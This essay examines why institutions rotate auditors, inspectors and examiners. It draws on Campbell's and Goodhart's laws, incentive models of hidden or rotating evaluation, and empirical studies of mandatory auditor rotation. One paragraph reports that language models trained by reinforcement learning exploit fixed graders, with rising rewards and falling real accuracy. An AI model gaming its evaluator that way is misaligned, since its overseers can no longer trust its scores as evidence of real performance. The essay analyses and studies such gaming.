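# Rotating Auditors and Varying Examiners: What Human Institutions Show About Gaming

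## What changing the examiner is meant to achieve

Institutions that judge performance often change the evaluator, meaning the auditor, inspector, examiner or test whose verdict has consequences. Companies replace their audit firms, tax offices reassign their officials, and examination boards write new questions every year. They usually do this because they fear gaming, which is any improvement in the verdict without a matching improvement in what the verdict should measure. An examiner who stays for years becomes predictable, and perhaps friendly, and both make gaming easier.

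The Dutch bank ING recently made such a change. The accounting firm KPMG had audited its accounts since January 2016 and reached the legal maximum of ten years at the end of 2025. Almost two years before that, ING (2024) announced that it would propose KPMG's rival Deloitte as the successor, after a tender overseen by a committee of ING's own supervisory board. According to ING's *Internal audit* page, shareholders appointed Deloitte on 22 April 2024 for a four-year term starting on 1 January 2026.

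The people who prepare the bank's accounts therefore had roughly twenty months to think about their new auditor. They could have used the time to keep better books, or to find out what Deloitte's auditors tend to check and tidy up those parts. They may already have been good at satisfying any auditor and needed to do neither. Or they could have carried on as before, in which case any new findings would come from new auditors looking at books kept in the same way. These possibilities are hard to tell apart from outside the bank.

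The stated aims of European law concern the auditor, so they do not settle whether rotation makes the company behave better. *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), guidelines from CEAOB, the body of EU audit supervisors, quotes the reason for a time limit, which is to counter the "familiarity threat" (the danger that long acquaintance dulls an auditor's judgement) and so strengthen independence. A 2011 European Union document stated that auditing without regular tenders and rotation had lost its professional scepticism.

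### Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Donald Campbell, an American social scientist who studied how governments evaluate their own programmes, described the underlying worry in a 1970s paper. According to what is known as Campbell's law, the more people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor.

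In one of Campbell's examples, some American police departments were under pressure to raise their clearance rate, the share of crimes they solved. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick found that a burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, and he believed that many of these confessions were false. The pressure therefore distorted both the clearance rate, which stopped tracking solved crimes, and sentencing, which rewarded burglars for admitting to more crimes. Campbell took such evidence seriously but admitted that most of it was anecdotal.

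Goodhart's law came from central banking. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, proposed it at a conference in Sydney in July 1975, and the Reserve Bank of Australia published the conference papers the following year. Central banks had targeted whichever measure of the money supply had tracked national income most steadily, and in many countries that relationship broke down once they began targeting the measure. Steele (1999) gives the law's wording in *What is Goodhart's Law?*: a regularity in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In Steele's example, wedding ring sales might predict births a year or so later, but if a government restricted ring sales to slow population growth, couples would marry and have children without rings.

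Nobody in the ring story cheats, and Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, uses much the same distinction to separate Campbell's law from Goodhart's. Campbell saw participants exploiting metrics, while Goodhart saw inferences about a system failing when its rules change. The popular version of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, is neither man's wording. FORRT's glossary entry for researchers, *Goodhart's Law*, credits it to Marilyn Strathern, who wrote it in 1997 about examination performance.

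Whether a new examiner can fix an evaluation depends on why the indicator failed. If people are gaming it, which is Campbell's problem, rotation may help by keeping them guessing about who will look and at what. Rotation is at most a partial remedy for Goodhart's problem, because a new examiner who relies on the same indicator will do no better than the old one if that indicator never had a causal connection with the goal.

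Campbell assumed, like many others at the time, that using several imperfect indicators would ease the problem, though he noted that V. F. Ridgway had doubted this in a 1956 essay on performance measures. AI researchers have taken up much the same dispute, because language models learn to exploit a fixed grader, the program or model that scores their outputs during training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) scored answers on a different random subset of the criteria at each training step. This reduced the late fall in a stronger outside judge's scores but did not prevent it. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained against the average verdict of four evaluator models still ended up with rising rewards and falling accuracy on mathematics problems.

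### Four things an institution can vary

Changing the examiner can be a form of a broader control called "contrived randomness". *Control Over Bureaucracy* (Hood, 1995) lists it among four basic ways governments keep officials in check, along with competition, mutuality and review. Examples include randomly reassigning tax officials and making snap inspections of schools and prisons. Evidence on one of these measures is of little use in judging the other, because reassignment changes who does the examining and snap inspections change its timing.

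When an institution changes who examines, the new person or firm has no old friendships with the examined party, which needs time to learn the new examiner's habits. But changing examiners cannot fix a blind spot they all share, where something important goes unchecked. Auditors with the same training and the same checklist may all miss the same things.

Changing the examiner can also change the questions. Daniel Koretz, who taught educational measurement at Harvard, explained why this matters in *What Does Educational Testing Really Tell Us?*, a 2008 interview with the blogger Eduwonkette. A test samples a small part of a large body of knowledge, much as an opinion poll samples a small share of voters. This does little harm when the result has no consequences, but high stakes give teachers a reason to concentrate on the sampled part and neglect the rest. Scores then rise more than knowledge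 does, which is called score inflation. Koretz says this requires the test to be somewhat predictable in its content, format, style or scoring. New questions in a familiar format may therefore change less than they seem to.

Manheim considers stronger methods of this kind, including keeping the metrics secret, drawing them at random, and choosing them only after the work is finished. If a university did not tell tenure candidates which metrics it would use to judge their research, they would have less reason to tailor their work to any one of them. But they could fairly complain that they could neither plan for the standard nor check that the university had applied it evenly. Unpredictability reduces trust, and people who cannot find out what an institution wants may fail to provide it.

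People who know the date of an inspection can window-dress, or improve things temporarily for the occasion, even when the inspector is a stranger. A surprise visit reduces the opportunity to do this, and an examination that people never recognise as one removes it.

Last, an institution can change who appoints and pays the examiner. The European Union's audit regulation states that the level and structure of an auditor's fees from one client can threaten the auditor's independence. A new auditor who is appointed by the company and hopes to keep the job has some of the same reasons as the old one to avoid displeasing the company.

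ING's change was narrow compared with this list. The bank ran a tender and got a new audit firm, which examines the same kind of annual accounts on a timetable that everybody knows. ING does restrain the commercial side of the relationship by requiring its audit committee to approve every service from the auditor in advance, partly so that the firm never audits its own work. Because the change was narrow, a finding that this kind of rotation has little effect would be weak evidence against surprise inspections or independently appointed examiners.

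### Four possible results

When an institution starts to vary its examiners, the examined party may respond by actually improving, because honest work is the only preparation that helps under every examiner. Or it may turn to evaluator-specific preparation, which targets the known habits of one evaluator or test and is of little use under another. Campbell reported an extreme case from Texarkana, where schools paid teaching contractors according to pupils' gains on an achievement test, and the contractors taught the answers to particular items on the final test.

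Another response is to develop a general skill at working out what any evaluator wants and supplying it. This skill carries over from one evaluator to the next, and practice with many examiners might develop it, which is a problem for supporters of rotation. Finally, conduct may not change at all while the institution gets better at detecting faults.

Distinguishing these results requires a criterion measure as well as the verdicts. A criterion measure is a measure of the real goal taken outside the evaluation, such as a car's actual emissions or an employee's later job performance.

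| Result | Verdict when a new examiner arrives | Criterion measure |
|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | Stays good or rises | Improves |
| Evaluator-specific preparation | Falls, then recovers as the newcomer's habits become known | Little change |
| General evaluator-reading skill | Stays good | Little change |
| Better detection, same conduct | Falls for as long as the newcomer is sharper | No change |

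Real improvement and skilful reading of evaluators look the same in the middle column. Evaluator-specific preparation and better detection also look the same there at first. A new inspector who finds more faults is a success for rotation in one respect, but the result is easy to misread. Suppose a company's accounts contain ten errors, of which the old auditor found three and the new one finds six. This is a fresh-look effect, in which a new evaluator finds problems that the previous one missed or had stopped looking for, and it is useful to anyone who relies on the accounts. But the next set of accounts may contain eight errors, ten or twelve, and the jump from three to six is compatible with all of these. Campbell likewise observed that, for many offences, changes in the recorded crime rate reflect changes in what the police do rather than in the number of crimes.

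A simple sum shows what is missing:

verdict = true quality + lift from preparation + leniency of the examiner

Changing the examiner can change all three terms on the right at once, but the verdict is a single number. With a criterion measure, a researcher can determine true quality and so tell whether anyone is really doing better. Separating the other two terms takes more evidence, for instance the new examiner's verdicts on people who had no chance to prepare for any examiner.

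Good criterion measures are scarce. Many important outcomes arrive too late to measure, as Manheim observes of education, whose goals may include a satisfying life and informed citizenship. A criterion measure also has to stay out of the reward system, or Campbell's law will apply to it too. Campbell's example was Chicago, where people in the region trusted the census more than the vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had always depended on the votes, while until recently little had depended on the census.

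### Competence and integrity

Even an accurate examination may not measure what its users need to know. Most examinations measure competence, the ability to do something well, and leave users to assume integrity, which here means doing it well when no examiner seems to be present.

*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?* (Rethans, Sturmans and colleagues, 1991) tested that assumption on family doctors in the Dutch province of Limburg. People trained to pose as patients visited the doctors' surgeries with a tension headache, acute diarrhoea, a painful shoulder or a request for a diabetes check-up. The doctors had consented to such visits at least a year before but did not know when to expect them, and they detected none. Five months after the visits, 34 of the doctors came to the medical school and saw the same four cases, played by different people. This time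 they knew it was a test, were under no time pressure and were told to do their best. In both settings the simulated patients recorded what the doctor did, using national standards for each complaint.

The doctors' total score, a count of actions across the four cases, was 49% higher in the test than in their own practices. Some of the increase was desirable, as obligatory actions rose from 37 to 49 out of a possible 68. But superfluous actions more than doubled, from 9 to 20, so the doctors were also padding. More troubling for licensing exams, total scores in the test had practically no correlation with total scores in practice (−0.04). A measure of efficiency, the share of obligatory actions among all actions divided by consultation time, correlated better, at 0.45.

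With 34 volunteers and four cases, the measured correlation could be near zero even if the real one were modest. The gap also doesn't amount to dishonesty. The doctors spent about 39 minutes on the four cases in their surgeries and 56 in the test, and a doctor with a full waiting room has reasons to leave things out. They also pointed out that they would normally spread a diabetes check over several appointments. Still, the design is close to ideal for the purpose, because the unrecognised visits provided a standard against which to check the examination. They showed that a doctor's count of correct actions under observation was a poor guide to the same count on an ordinary working day.

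New examiners and unfamiliar questions give better evidence of competence, because they can expose someone who has learned only how to satisfy one examiner. They give little evidence of integrity, because a person who knows that an examination is under way can make a special effort for each new examiner. To test integrity, the institution has to vary the timing or the conditions so that people can't tell they are being examined, and it has to check whether they noticed. Rethans and colleagues checked by asking their doctors to report every patient they suspected of being a plant.

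## What economic theory predicts when examinations vary

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) examines what people do when only part of their work is rewarded. One of its examples is an American dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the narrow skills on the tests.

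In the model, a worker divides effort among several tasks, and an employer can pay only for what it can measure. The worker puts more effort into each task until the extra pay no longer justifies the extra work. If the tasks draw on the same limited time and attention, effort on one makes effort on the others harder. In that case, a bonus for test scores makes teachers work harder on tested skills and less on untested ones.

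In an extreme case, a builder is content to work up to forty hours a week for a flat wage, and the homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not how careful the work is. Under the flat wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided between speed and care, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible split. If there is any bonus for speed, every hour of careful work costs the builder money, so the builder spends no time on care. If a careless job is worthless, the best contract has no bonus, even for a builder who is indifferent to risk.

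This depends on the tasks competing with each other. If teaching basic skills makes reasoning easier to teach, a bonus for basic skills helps both. It also depends on people doing some unmeasured work without a reward, which Holmstrom and Milgrom assume and most earlier models did not. Their remedies are to weaken the rewards, or to give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another. Varying the examination is a different remedy, because people who can't tell which tasks will count may attend to all of them.

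### Announcing the topics or hiding them

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, studied this remedy by comparing examinations with the policing of speeding. Drivers who know where the police are have a reason to slow down only there. If the police hide, drivers have some reason to slow down everywhere, but a weaker one than they would have at a known police location.

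Suppose a course has 100 topics, the examination covers 10 of them, and a student suffers a penalty of 10 for each tested topic they don't know. If the examiner announces the topics, learning one of those 10 is worth 10 and learning any other topic is worth nothing. If the examiner keeps them secret, each topic has a one in ten chance of being tested, so learning it is worth 10 × 1/10 = 1.

| Cost of learning one topic | Topics learned if announced | Topics learned if hidden |
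|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 |
| 12 | 0 | 0 |

Announcing what will be tested gives students ten topics worth 10 each, while secrecy spreads the same total incentive over a hundred topics worth 1 each. Under secrecy, a student who needs 0.5 units of effort per topic has reason to learn them all, but one who needs 2 units gives up. Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find the task hard, which for slow learners means telling them exactly what the test requires.

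In a class made up of these first two types, secrecy produces more total learning once more than one student in ten is a fast learner, but the fast learners do all of it. The examiner could bring the slow learners back by raising the penalty above 20 or by testing more than 20 topics, but longer examinations cost money and heavier penalties strengthen the motive to cheat. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2010), in *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns*, made a related case for concentration in policing. They found that intermittent bursts of heavy surveillance can be part of the best strategy for a variety of police objectives, and Belgian traffic data supported some of the theory's implications.

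### Three inspectors and an item nobody checks

Lazear's student either learns a topic or doesn't, whereas a kitchen can be more or less clean. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, built a model of restaurant hygiene to interpret inspection records from Florida. For each item on the inspection list, the restaurant chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the violations that remain equal 1 minus that effort. It wants to minimise the sum of three costs:

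fine × expected detection × (1 − effort) + outside cost × (1 − effort) + effort-cost parameter × effort²

Expected detection is the chance that the inspector finds a violation. The outside cost is what a violation costs the restaurant even if no inspector finds it, for example through bad publicity after an outbreak of food poisoning. Because effort enters as a square, each further improvement costs more than the last. The restaurant stops when further effort costs as much as it saves, which gives

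effort = (fine × expected detection + outside cost) / (2 × effort-cost parameter)

Now suppose there are three inspectors. One checks only item A, one only B and one only C, and each finds every violation on their own item. Nobody checks D. The fine is 6, the outside cost is 1 and the effort-cost parameter is 5.

If the inspector who checks A comes every time, effort on A is (6 × 1 + 1)/10 = 0.7, and effort on each of the other items is 1/10 = 0.1. If the agency instead draws one of the three inspectors at random and the restaurant can't tell which, expected detection is one third for each of A, B and C, and effort on each is (2 + 1)/10 = 0.3.

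| Who may come | A | B | C | D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the inspector who checks A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of three, drawn at random | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| One of four, the fourth checking D | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Rotation spreads the restaurant's effort but leaves the total at 1.0, because effort rises in proportion to expected detection and each visit brings the same amount of detection whoever makes it.

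Item D is a shared blind spot because no inspector checks it. If the agency hired a hundred more inspectors to check A, B or C, effort on D would remain at 0.1, and only the outside cost keeps it that high. To raise it, the agency has to put D on an inspector's list or make violations on D more costly in some other way, such as by making it easier for customers to sue.

Jin and Lee assume that effort on one item does not make effort on another harder, so in their model D is merely neglected. D would do worse under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption, because if all four items compete for the same staff hours, every hour is worth more on A, B or C than on D, and D gets none. Rotation would still keep staff from neglecting any of A, B and C in favor of the others, but it would not lead them to spend any hours on D.

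The example also simplifies the inspectors' behavior. In the full model, they choose how hard to look, and they look less hard where they expect little dirt, so a cleaner kitchen gets a laxer inspection. The violations they report equal the actual dirt multiplied by the share they detect, so Jin and Lee can only partly separate compliance from detection in the inspection records.

### When the restaurant knows who is coming

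The restaurant spreads its effort over A, B and C only if it has to choose that effort before it knows which inspector will come. Jin and Lee assume this timing in their model, where the restaurant responds to the inspector it expects and the actual inspector then arrives unannounced. They also consider what the restaurant would do if it learned who was next, for example from the previous inspector, and conclude that it would clean to suit that person's tastes.

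In the example, the restaurant's best response to an announced rotation is to prepare for each inspector separately. It puts 0.7 into A before the first visit, 0.7 into B before the second and 0.7 into C before the third, leaving the other two items at 0.1 each time. Over the full cycle, average effort on each item is (0.7 + 0.1 + 0.1)/3 = 0.3, the same as when the inspector's identity was hidden. But each inspector now finds violations of 0.3 on the item he or she checks, instead of the 0.7 he or she would have found on a surprise visit. The agency would therefore see violations fall by more than half, although the kitchen was on average no cleaner.

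A good guess has a similar but weaker effect. If the restaurant thinks there is an 80% chance that the next inspector is the one who checks A, and a 10% chance for each of the others, it puts 0.58 into A and 0.16 into each of B and C.

Whether it matters that a rotation is announced depends on the kind of effort. A restaurant can scrub a different counter before each visit, but a refrigerator bought for one inspector will still be there for the next. The restaurant has to make durable improvements with the whole cycle of inspectors in mind, so an announced rotation spreads that effort as well as a secret one. Rotation therefore spreads effort only if people can't tailor it once they know who is coming, either because they find out too late or because the effort is hard to reverse.

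ING knew almost two years ahead that Deloitte would be its next audit firm, so the rotation did not hide the evaluator's identity. ING may still have been unsure which accounts Deloitte's staff would choose to examine, and a new auditor is partly hidden as long as its habits are unknown.

The model also gives a way to check whether restaurants know in advance who will inspect them next. Suppose a restaurant has adapted to a lenient inspector, expects the same person back, and gets a stricter one. The stricter inspector will find extra violations on the first visit, some of which will disappear by the second as the restaurant adjusts. If restaurants always knew who was coming, they would prepare for that inspector, and none of the increase would come from having catered to the previous one.

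### Keeping the weights secret on purpose

An institution can also keep the same evaluator and hide how much each part of the work will count. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates would have to prepare the whole field if they did not know which part would come up. Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood made the same case for English hospitals in the *British Medical Journal* in 2004, after hospitals had learned to game published performance indicators.

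Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and Strategic Opacity in Incentive Provision*, worked out when this reasoning holds. In their model, an employee has two tasks and privately knows which is easier. The employer wants both done, because one is of limited use without the other. If the employer publishes equal rewards, the employee does only the easier task. A higher reward for the harder task would lead the employee to balance the two, but the employer doesn't know which task is harder. Offering a choice of contracts also fails, because at least one kind of employee will pick the contract that overpays for the easy task.

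Suppose instead that the employer announces that a coin toss will decide which task earns the bonus, and that the employee must choose efforts without knowing the result. An employee who dislikes risk will do some of each task as insurance. With one task 20% more costly than the other and a bonus rate of 1, their formulas give these efforts:

| Employee's aversion to risk | Easier task | Harder task |
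|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The first row shows that randomness alone does not balance effort. An employee who is indifferent to risk cares only about the average reward, which is the same for both tasks, and so still does only the easier one. Lazear's fast learner did not need to fear risk to learn all 100 topics, because in that example learning one topic did not make the next harder. When tasks compete, as they usually do when time is short, Bentham's argument holds only if people fear a bad draw. A student with one chance at an entrance examination probably does. A large company that can absorb one poor inspection may not, and hidden weights would then do less to balance its effort.

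Risk aversion also makes the scheme expensive, because the employer has to pay people more to accept the gamble. Ederer and colleagues prove that open rewards are better if the employer knows which task is easier, if the employee is not risk-averse enough for secrecy to make them do both, or if the employer's need for balance is weaker than the employee's preference for one task. Secrecy works best when the employee only slightly prefers one task, strongly dislikes risk, and works for someone who badly needs both done. Measurement errors that are small or affect both tasks alike also favour secrecy.

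When a job has many tasks, the employer can reduce measurement costs by rewarding only a few tasks chosen at random. Rewarding fewer tasks gives the employee a stronger incentive to balance effort across all of them, but it also increases the employee's risk. An ordinary examination samples a syllabus in much the same way. The method works only if every task has some chance of being chosen.

### Tests that never repeat

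School tests are rarely as secret as these models assume. To compare this year's scores with last year's, an education authority has to put both tests on a common scale, which usually requires repeating some questions and formats. Barlevy and Neal (2011), in *Pay for Percentile*, point out that this repetition lets teachers predict the next test and coach for it, a well-documented problem. Repeating fewer questions would reduce coaching but also make the scale less reliable.

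They propose basing teachers' bonuses on pupils' ranks instead of the scale. At the end of the year, the authority ranks each pupil on a test against others who started the year at the same level in similar classes. A pupil who does better than 60% of this group adds 0.6 to the teacher's index, and the teacher's bonus is proportional to the sum over the class. Since only the ranking counts, the authority can write a new test every year, with no repeated items and no common format. If a test is too hard, it is too hard for everyone, so the ranks are unaffected.

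Under certain conditions, the scheme leads every teacher to give each pupil the amount of effort that is best for society. Luck must play a large enough part in the ranking. Otherwise, the bonus in the model would be so small that a teacher would do better to slacken and lose than to work hard for it. Teachers must also compete with others of similar ability, or at least have no private knowledge of how they compare.

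Authorities still want to know whether pupils are learning more than they did ten years ago, and ranks don't show this. Barlevy and Neal suggest measuring it with a separate test that carries no rewards. This test can safely repeat its questions because nobody gains from coaching for it. It would also come close to a criterion measure for the test that determines pay.

The proposal does not address outright cheating, as they acknowledge, or qualities such as creativity and curiosity that may be missing from the curriculum. Those qualities are in the same position as item D. In the main model, teachers can only tutor individual pupils or teach the whole class. Both raise real skill, and the test ranks pupils by that skill, apart from random error. The model therefore assumes that teachers can't coach pupils for an unfamiliar test, so it can't show whether some kinds of test preparation would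 work on any test.

The payment rule has some experimental support. *Pay by Design*, a report on a randomized trial with mathematics teachers in 216 primary schools in western China, found that teachers on a pay-for-percentile scheme outperformed those on two simpler schemes that also ranked teachers. But the trial compared ways of turning pupils' scores into pay, so it is not evidence that changing the questions prevents coaching.

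### Fixed motives and no skill at reading evaluators

All of these models predict what people will do from fixed motives. Holmstrom and Milgrom's builder enjoys the same amount of work whatever the contract. But years of inspections might make a restaurant owner care more about hygiene, or come to see it as something one does for inspectors. The models can't predict either change.

These models also don't allow anyone to get better at reading evaluators. Holmstrom and Milgrom allow for manipulation, such as massaging the accounts, but assume that practice doesn't make it easier. Jin and Lee's restaurant learns one inspector's tastes, then has to start from the beginning with the next inspector, and never gets faster at learning them.

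Suppose the manager could learn to size up any inspector within minutes and steer the visit away from whatever was dirty. If three inspectors rotate, knowing one inspector's habits helps on a third of visits, while this general skill helps on all of them, as does keeping the whole kitchen clean. Rotation therefore makes it less worthwhile to prepare for a particular inspector but does not make the general skill less useful. Whether the manager works on cleaning or on handling inspectors will depend on how much time and money each takes and on how much easier handling inspectors becomes with practice. None of these models includes the effect of practice.

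## Company records before and after auditors rotate

Italy has required its listed companies to change audit firms periodically since 1975, and many other countries have since tried some version of the rule. Company records from these countries are the largest body of evidence on what happens when an institution replaces an evaluator on a fixed schedule. The records are hard to interpret because the company drafts the published accounts and the auditor checks them, so either may be responsible if the accounts improve after a rotation.

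### Why it matters who picks the auditor

A company's managers prepare its accounts. Shareholders and lenders can't inspect the books themselves, so they rely on an outside auditor to look for material misstatements, meaning errors or falsehoods large enough to mislead a reader. When the auditor finds one, the managers usually correct it before publication. If they refuse, the auditor can issue a modified opinion, a public warning about the accounts.

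A company pays for its own audit, and its managers have a large say in who does it. An auditor who already knows a client's business can audit it more cheaply than a newcomer, so every further year with that client is profitable. An auditor who rejects a doubtful figure puts these profits, which economists call quasi-rents, at risk. The company can also look for another auditor who will accept the figure, a practice called opinion shopping.

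A time limit reduces the profits that an auditor can lose by being strict. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, describes the other effects that supporters and opponents of rotation expect. Supporters hope for a fresh look from someone who did not approve last year's methods. They also expect the outgoing auditor to work harder at the end, since a successor will soon check the same books and may find embarrassing mistakes. Opponents answer that a new auditor knows least about the client in the first year and may miss errors that the old one would have caught. They also argue that an auditor with a fixed departure date has less reason to learn the business.

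Partner rotation is milder than firm rotation. It replaces the individual in charge of the audit and keeps the firm, its files and most of its staff, so less knowledge is lost. But the new partner has to criticise a colleague's work, and the firm still wants to keep the client.

Neither measure stops opinion shopping, because the company still chooses its next audit firm. Firm rotation may even help a company that wants a more lenient auditor, by giving it an innocent reason for a change that investors would otherwise find suspicious.

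### The rules now in force

Florio lists requirements in more than 60 countries, and several of those countries have reversed course at least once.

| Place | Limit for the audit partner | Limit for the audit firm |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Five years | None |
| European Union | Seven years, or less in some countries | Ten years, with possible extensions |
| Italy | Seven years | Nine years |
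| China | Five years | Only for financial institutions and state-owned enterprises |
| South Korea | Partner rotation since 2001 | Six years with auditors the company chooses, then three with one the regulator assigns |
| South Africa | Partner rotation since 2009 | None, after a court set the rule aside |

American accountants introduced a seven-year limit for audit partners in 1978, and Congress shortened it to five after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. In 2011 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates American auditors, asked for comments on requiring companies to rotate audit firms as well. It received 684 letters, most of them hostile. In 2013 the House passed a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring this, but the Senate did not pass it. The PCAOB still dropped the idea in early 2014 under political pressure, according to *Empirical Evidence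 on Audit Quality Under a Dual Mandatory Auditor Rotation Rule* (Horton, Livne and Pettinicchio, 2020).

After the financial crisis, by contrast, the European Union decided to require companies to change audit firms as well as partners. Since June 2016, listed companies, banks and insurers have had to change firms after ten years. But a member state may extend the limit to 20 years if the company holds a public tender, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly (Federsel, 2024, *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?*).

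South Africa's regulator announced in 2017 that firm rotation would start in 2023. Some companies changed firms early, before a court set the rule aside. South Korea required firm rotation from 2006 to 2010 and later adopted its present system, the only one in the table that takes the choice of auditor away from the company.

### 128 studies and a near tie

Florio collected 128 empirical studies published between 2000 and 2022. Of these, 43 found rotation beneficial, 41 found it harmful and 33 were neutral. The other 11 reached one conclusion about partner rotation and another about firm rotation.

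The near tie does not show that rotation has no effect. The count gives a questionnaire with 21 respondents the same weight as an analysis of tens of thousands of annual accounts. It also combines studies of audit quality with studies of what auditors and investors thought of the rule.

A worse problem is that most research on firm rotation did not observe compulsory rotation. Of the 80 studies only on firm rotation, 28 came from places where the rule was in force. Another 26 came from the United States, which has never required firms to rotate. American researchers mostly compared companies that had kept their audit firm for many years with companies that had recently changed, and found that the first group had better accounts. But those companies and auditors had chosen whether to stay together. If an auditor drops a client as too risky, the client appears in the data as a new relationship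 with bad accounts. Forcing healthy companies to change auditors would not produce the same pattern.

Studies from countries that actually required firm rotation were, on the whole, more favorable to it. Florio found no archival study from Brazil, Italy, Nigeria or Turkey in which firm rotation harmed audit quality, and more of the studies reported a benefit than no effect. In South Korea and Indonesia, however, studies found that quality fell under the rule and recovered after its repeal.

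Experience also changed some opinions. In a survey before the rule took effect, South African auditors, finance directors and audit committee chairs expected it to raise costs for both audit firms and companies. Harber and colleagues (2022) later heard from committee chairs whose companies had changed firms early. These chairs valued the new firm's challenge more than they had expected and missed the old firm's knowledge less. Their companies had changed voluntarily, though, and people who choose a change may be inclined to think well of it.

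### What the usual measures can detect

Ideally, researchers would compare each company's accounts with what really happened in the business. Nobody has that information for thousands of companies, so researchers use substitute measures.

The most common substitute is discretionary accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that has not yet passed through the bank account, such as a sale for which the customer has not paid. Managers have some freedom in estimating them, so researchers work out a normal level and treat the remainder as a sign of manipulation. One version, which Horton and colleagues used, looks at working capital, here mainly stock and unpaid customer invoices minus short-term bills:

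abnormal working capital = |this year's working capital − last year's working capital × (this year's sales / last year's sales)|

Suppose a company had working capital of 20 on sales of 100, and its sales then rose to 110. The formula predicts working capital of 22. If the accounts show 27, the abnormal part is 5. Researchers divide this by the company's total assets to compare large and small companies.

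The extra 5 might be invoices for sales that never took place, or stock that the company bought for a large order. If the figure falls to zero after a rotation, the measure can't show whether the managers stopped inflating their sales, the new auditor made them remove the inflated part, or the order shipped.

Audit adjustments, the corrections an auditor makes to draft accounts before publication, reflect the auditor's own work more directly. But a year without adjustments may mean either that the draft accounts were accurate or that the auditor was careless.

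Restatements are more useful for studying honesty. A company restates its accounts when it publicly corrects an earlier report. The year of the original error is evidence about the company's conduct and the auditor's failure to catch it, while the year of the announcement is evidence about detection.

### American partners and old errors

Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used both dates. The PCAOB gave them confidential records showing which partner audited each client, which outsiders could not determine at the time. Their sample had 17,903 yearly observations on 3,333 companies between 2008 and 2014, all clients of the six largest audit firms. It included 3,852 partner changes, about 62% of them at the five-year limit. They followed each company over its partners' terms so that lasting differences between companies would not distort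 the result.

Reports from the end of a partner's term needed restating no more often than reports from the beginning. If managers had learned to exploit a partner's habits, or if partners had grown too friendly to object, errors should have become more common with time. But companies announced restatements more often in the first two years after a rotation. Federsel describes similar findings from another American study, by Laurion and colleagues (2017), in which misstatements were as common after partners rotated as before, but companies discovered and announced more of them.

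This is the clearest evidence in the auditing literature on whether clients became more honest. It suggests that new partners found more old errors and that companies did not make fewer new ones.

This evidence has two limitations. Restatements include only the errors that somebody eventually found, so a misstatement that every partner overlooks never enters the data. Also, every company in the sample was already subject to the five-year rule, so a flat error rate over five years could mean either that familiarity does no harm or that five years is too short for the harm to appear. Gipper and colleagues consider the second explanation plausible.

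The study's other measures gave similar results. PCAOB inspectors found deficiencies in 34% of the audits they inspected, and the rate was unrelated to how long the partner had been in charge. Accruals changed by about 0.02% of a company's assets per year of the partner's term. That change is indistinguishable from zero, and the sample was large enough to detect a change of 0.07%.

The small effects are less surprising because partners perform so little of the audit themselves. The median lead partner spent 293 hours on a client, or 4.5% of the total for the median audit. Audit firms also worked to smooth the handover. Total hours rose in the new partner's first year even though fees fell. Judging by the pattern of hours at large clients, the next partner appears to have "shadowed" the outgoing one during the last year. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but it also makes the successor's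 view less fresh, since they have spent a year learning the predecessor's approach.

Changes of audit firm had larger effects. In the 431 cases in the sample, the new firm was more likely to report serious weaknesses in the client's financial controls, and the PCAOB was more likely to find fault with the new firm's audit. New firms apparently noticed more but also made more mistakes. No law required these changes, however, and a company that changes auditors voluntarily may already be in trouble.

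Some partner changes were also a consequence of bad audits. When a partner left before the five-year limit without a visible reason such as retirement or promotion, it was more likely that the client had restated its accounts or that the PCAOB had criticised the audit. A study that combines these departures with compulsory ones may therefore attribute to rotation problems that came before it.

### Corrections before publication in China

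In *Does mandatory rotation of audit partners improve audit quality?*, Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied audit adjustments in China before and after mandatory changes of audit partner. Auditors made adjustments more often in the departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first.

The increase in the last year is what we would expect if partners feared that a successor would expose their mistakes. Gipper and colleagues found no sign of this in the United States, where lead partners spent fewer hours on a client towards the end of their term.

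The additional adjustments probably made the published accounts more accurate, but they are poor evidence that the companies became more honest. A company that had corrected its books for the new partner would have needed fewer adjustments. The Chinese result therefore looks like better detection, as the American one does, but in China the corrections came before investors saw the accounts. The result may also understate the effect of a full change of partners, since two partners are responsible for a Chinese audit and, as Horton and colleagues note, only one rotates.

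### New firms choose different topics

European audit reports show directly where auditors focus their attention. Since 2017, auditors of listed companies in the EU have had to publish key audit matters, the issues they judged most significant in that year's audit. Typical examples are the value of an acquired business or the timing of revenue. Federsel compared key audit matters from one year to the next for 1,542 non-financial companies in 29 countries between 2018 and 2022, using 6,103 yearly observations.

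| What changed that year | Number of cases | Share of topics that were new | Topics dropped, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm nor partner | 4,459 | 19% | 0.61 |
| Partner only | 1,089 | 22% | 0.71 |
| Audit firm | 555 | 37% | 1.12 |

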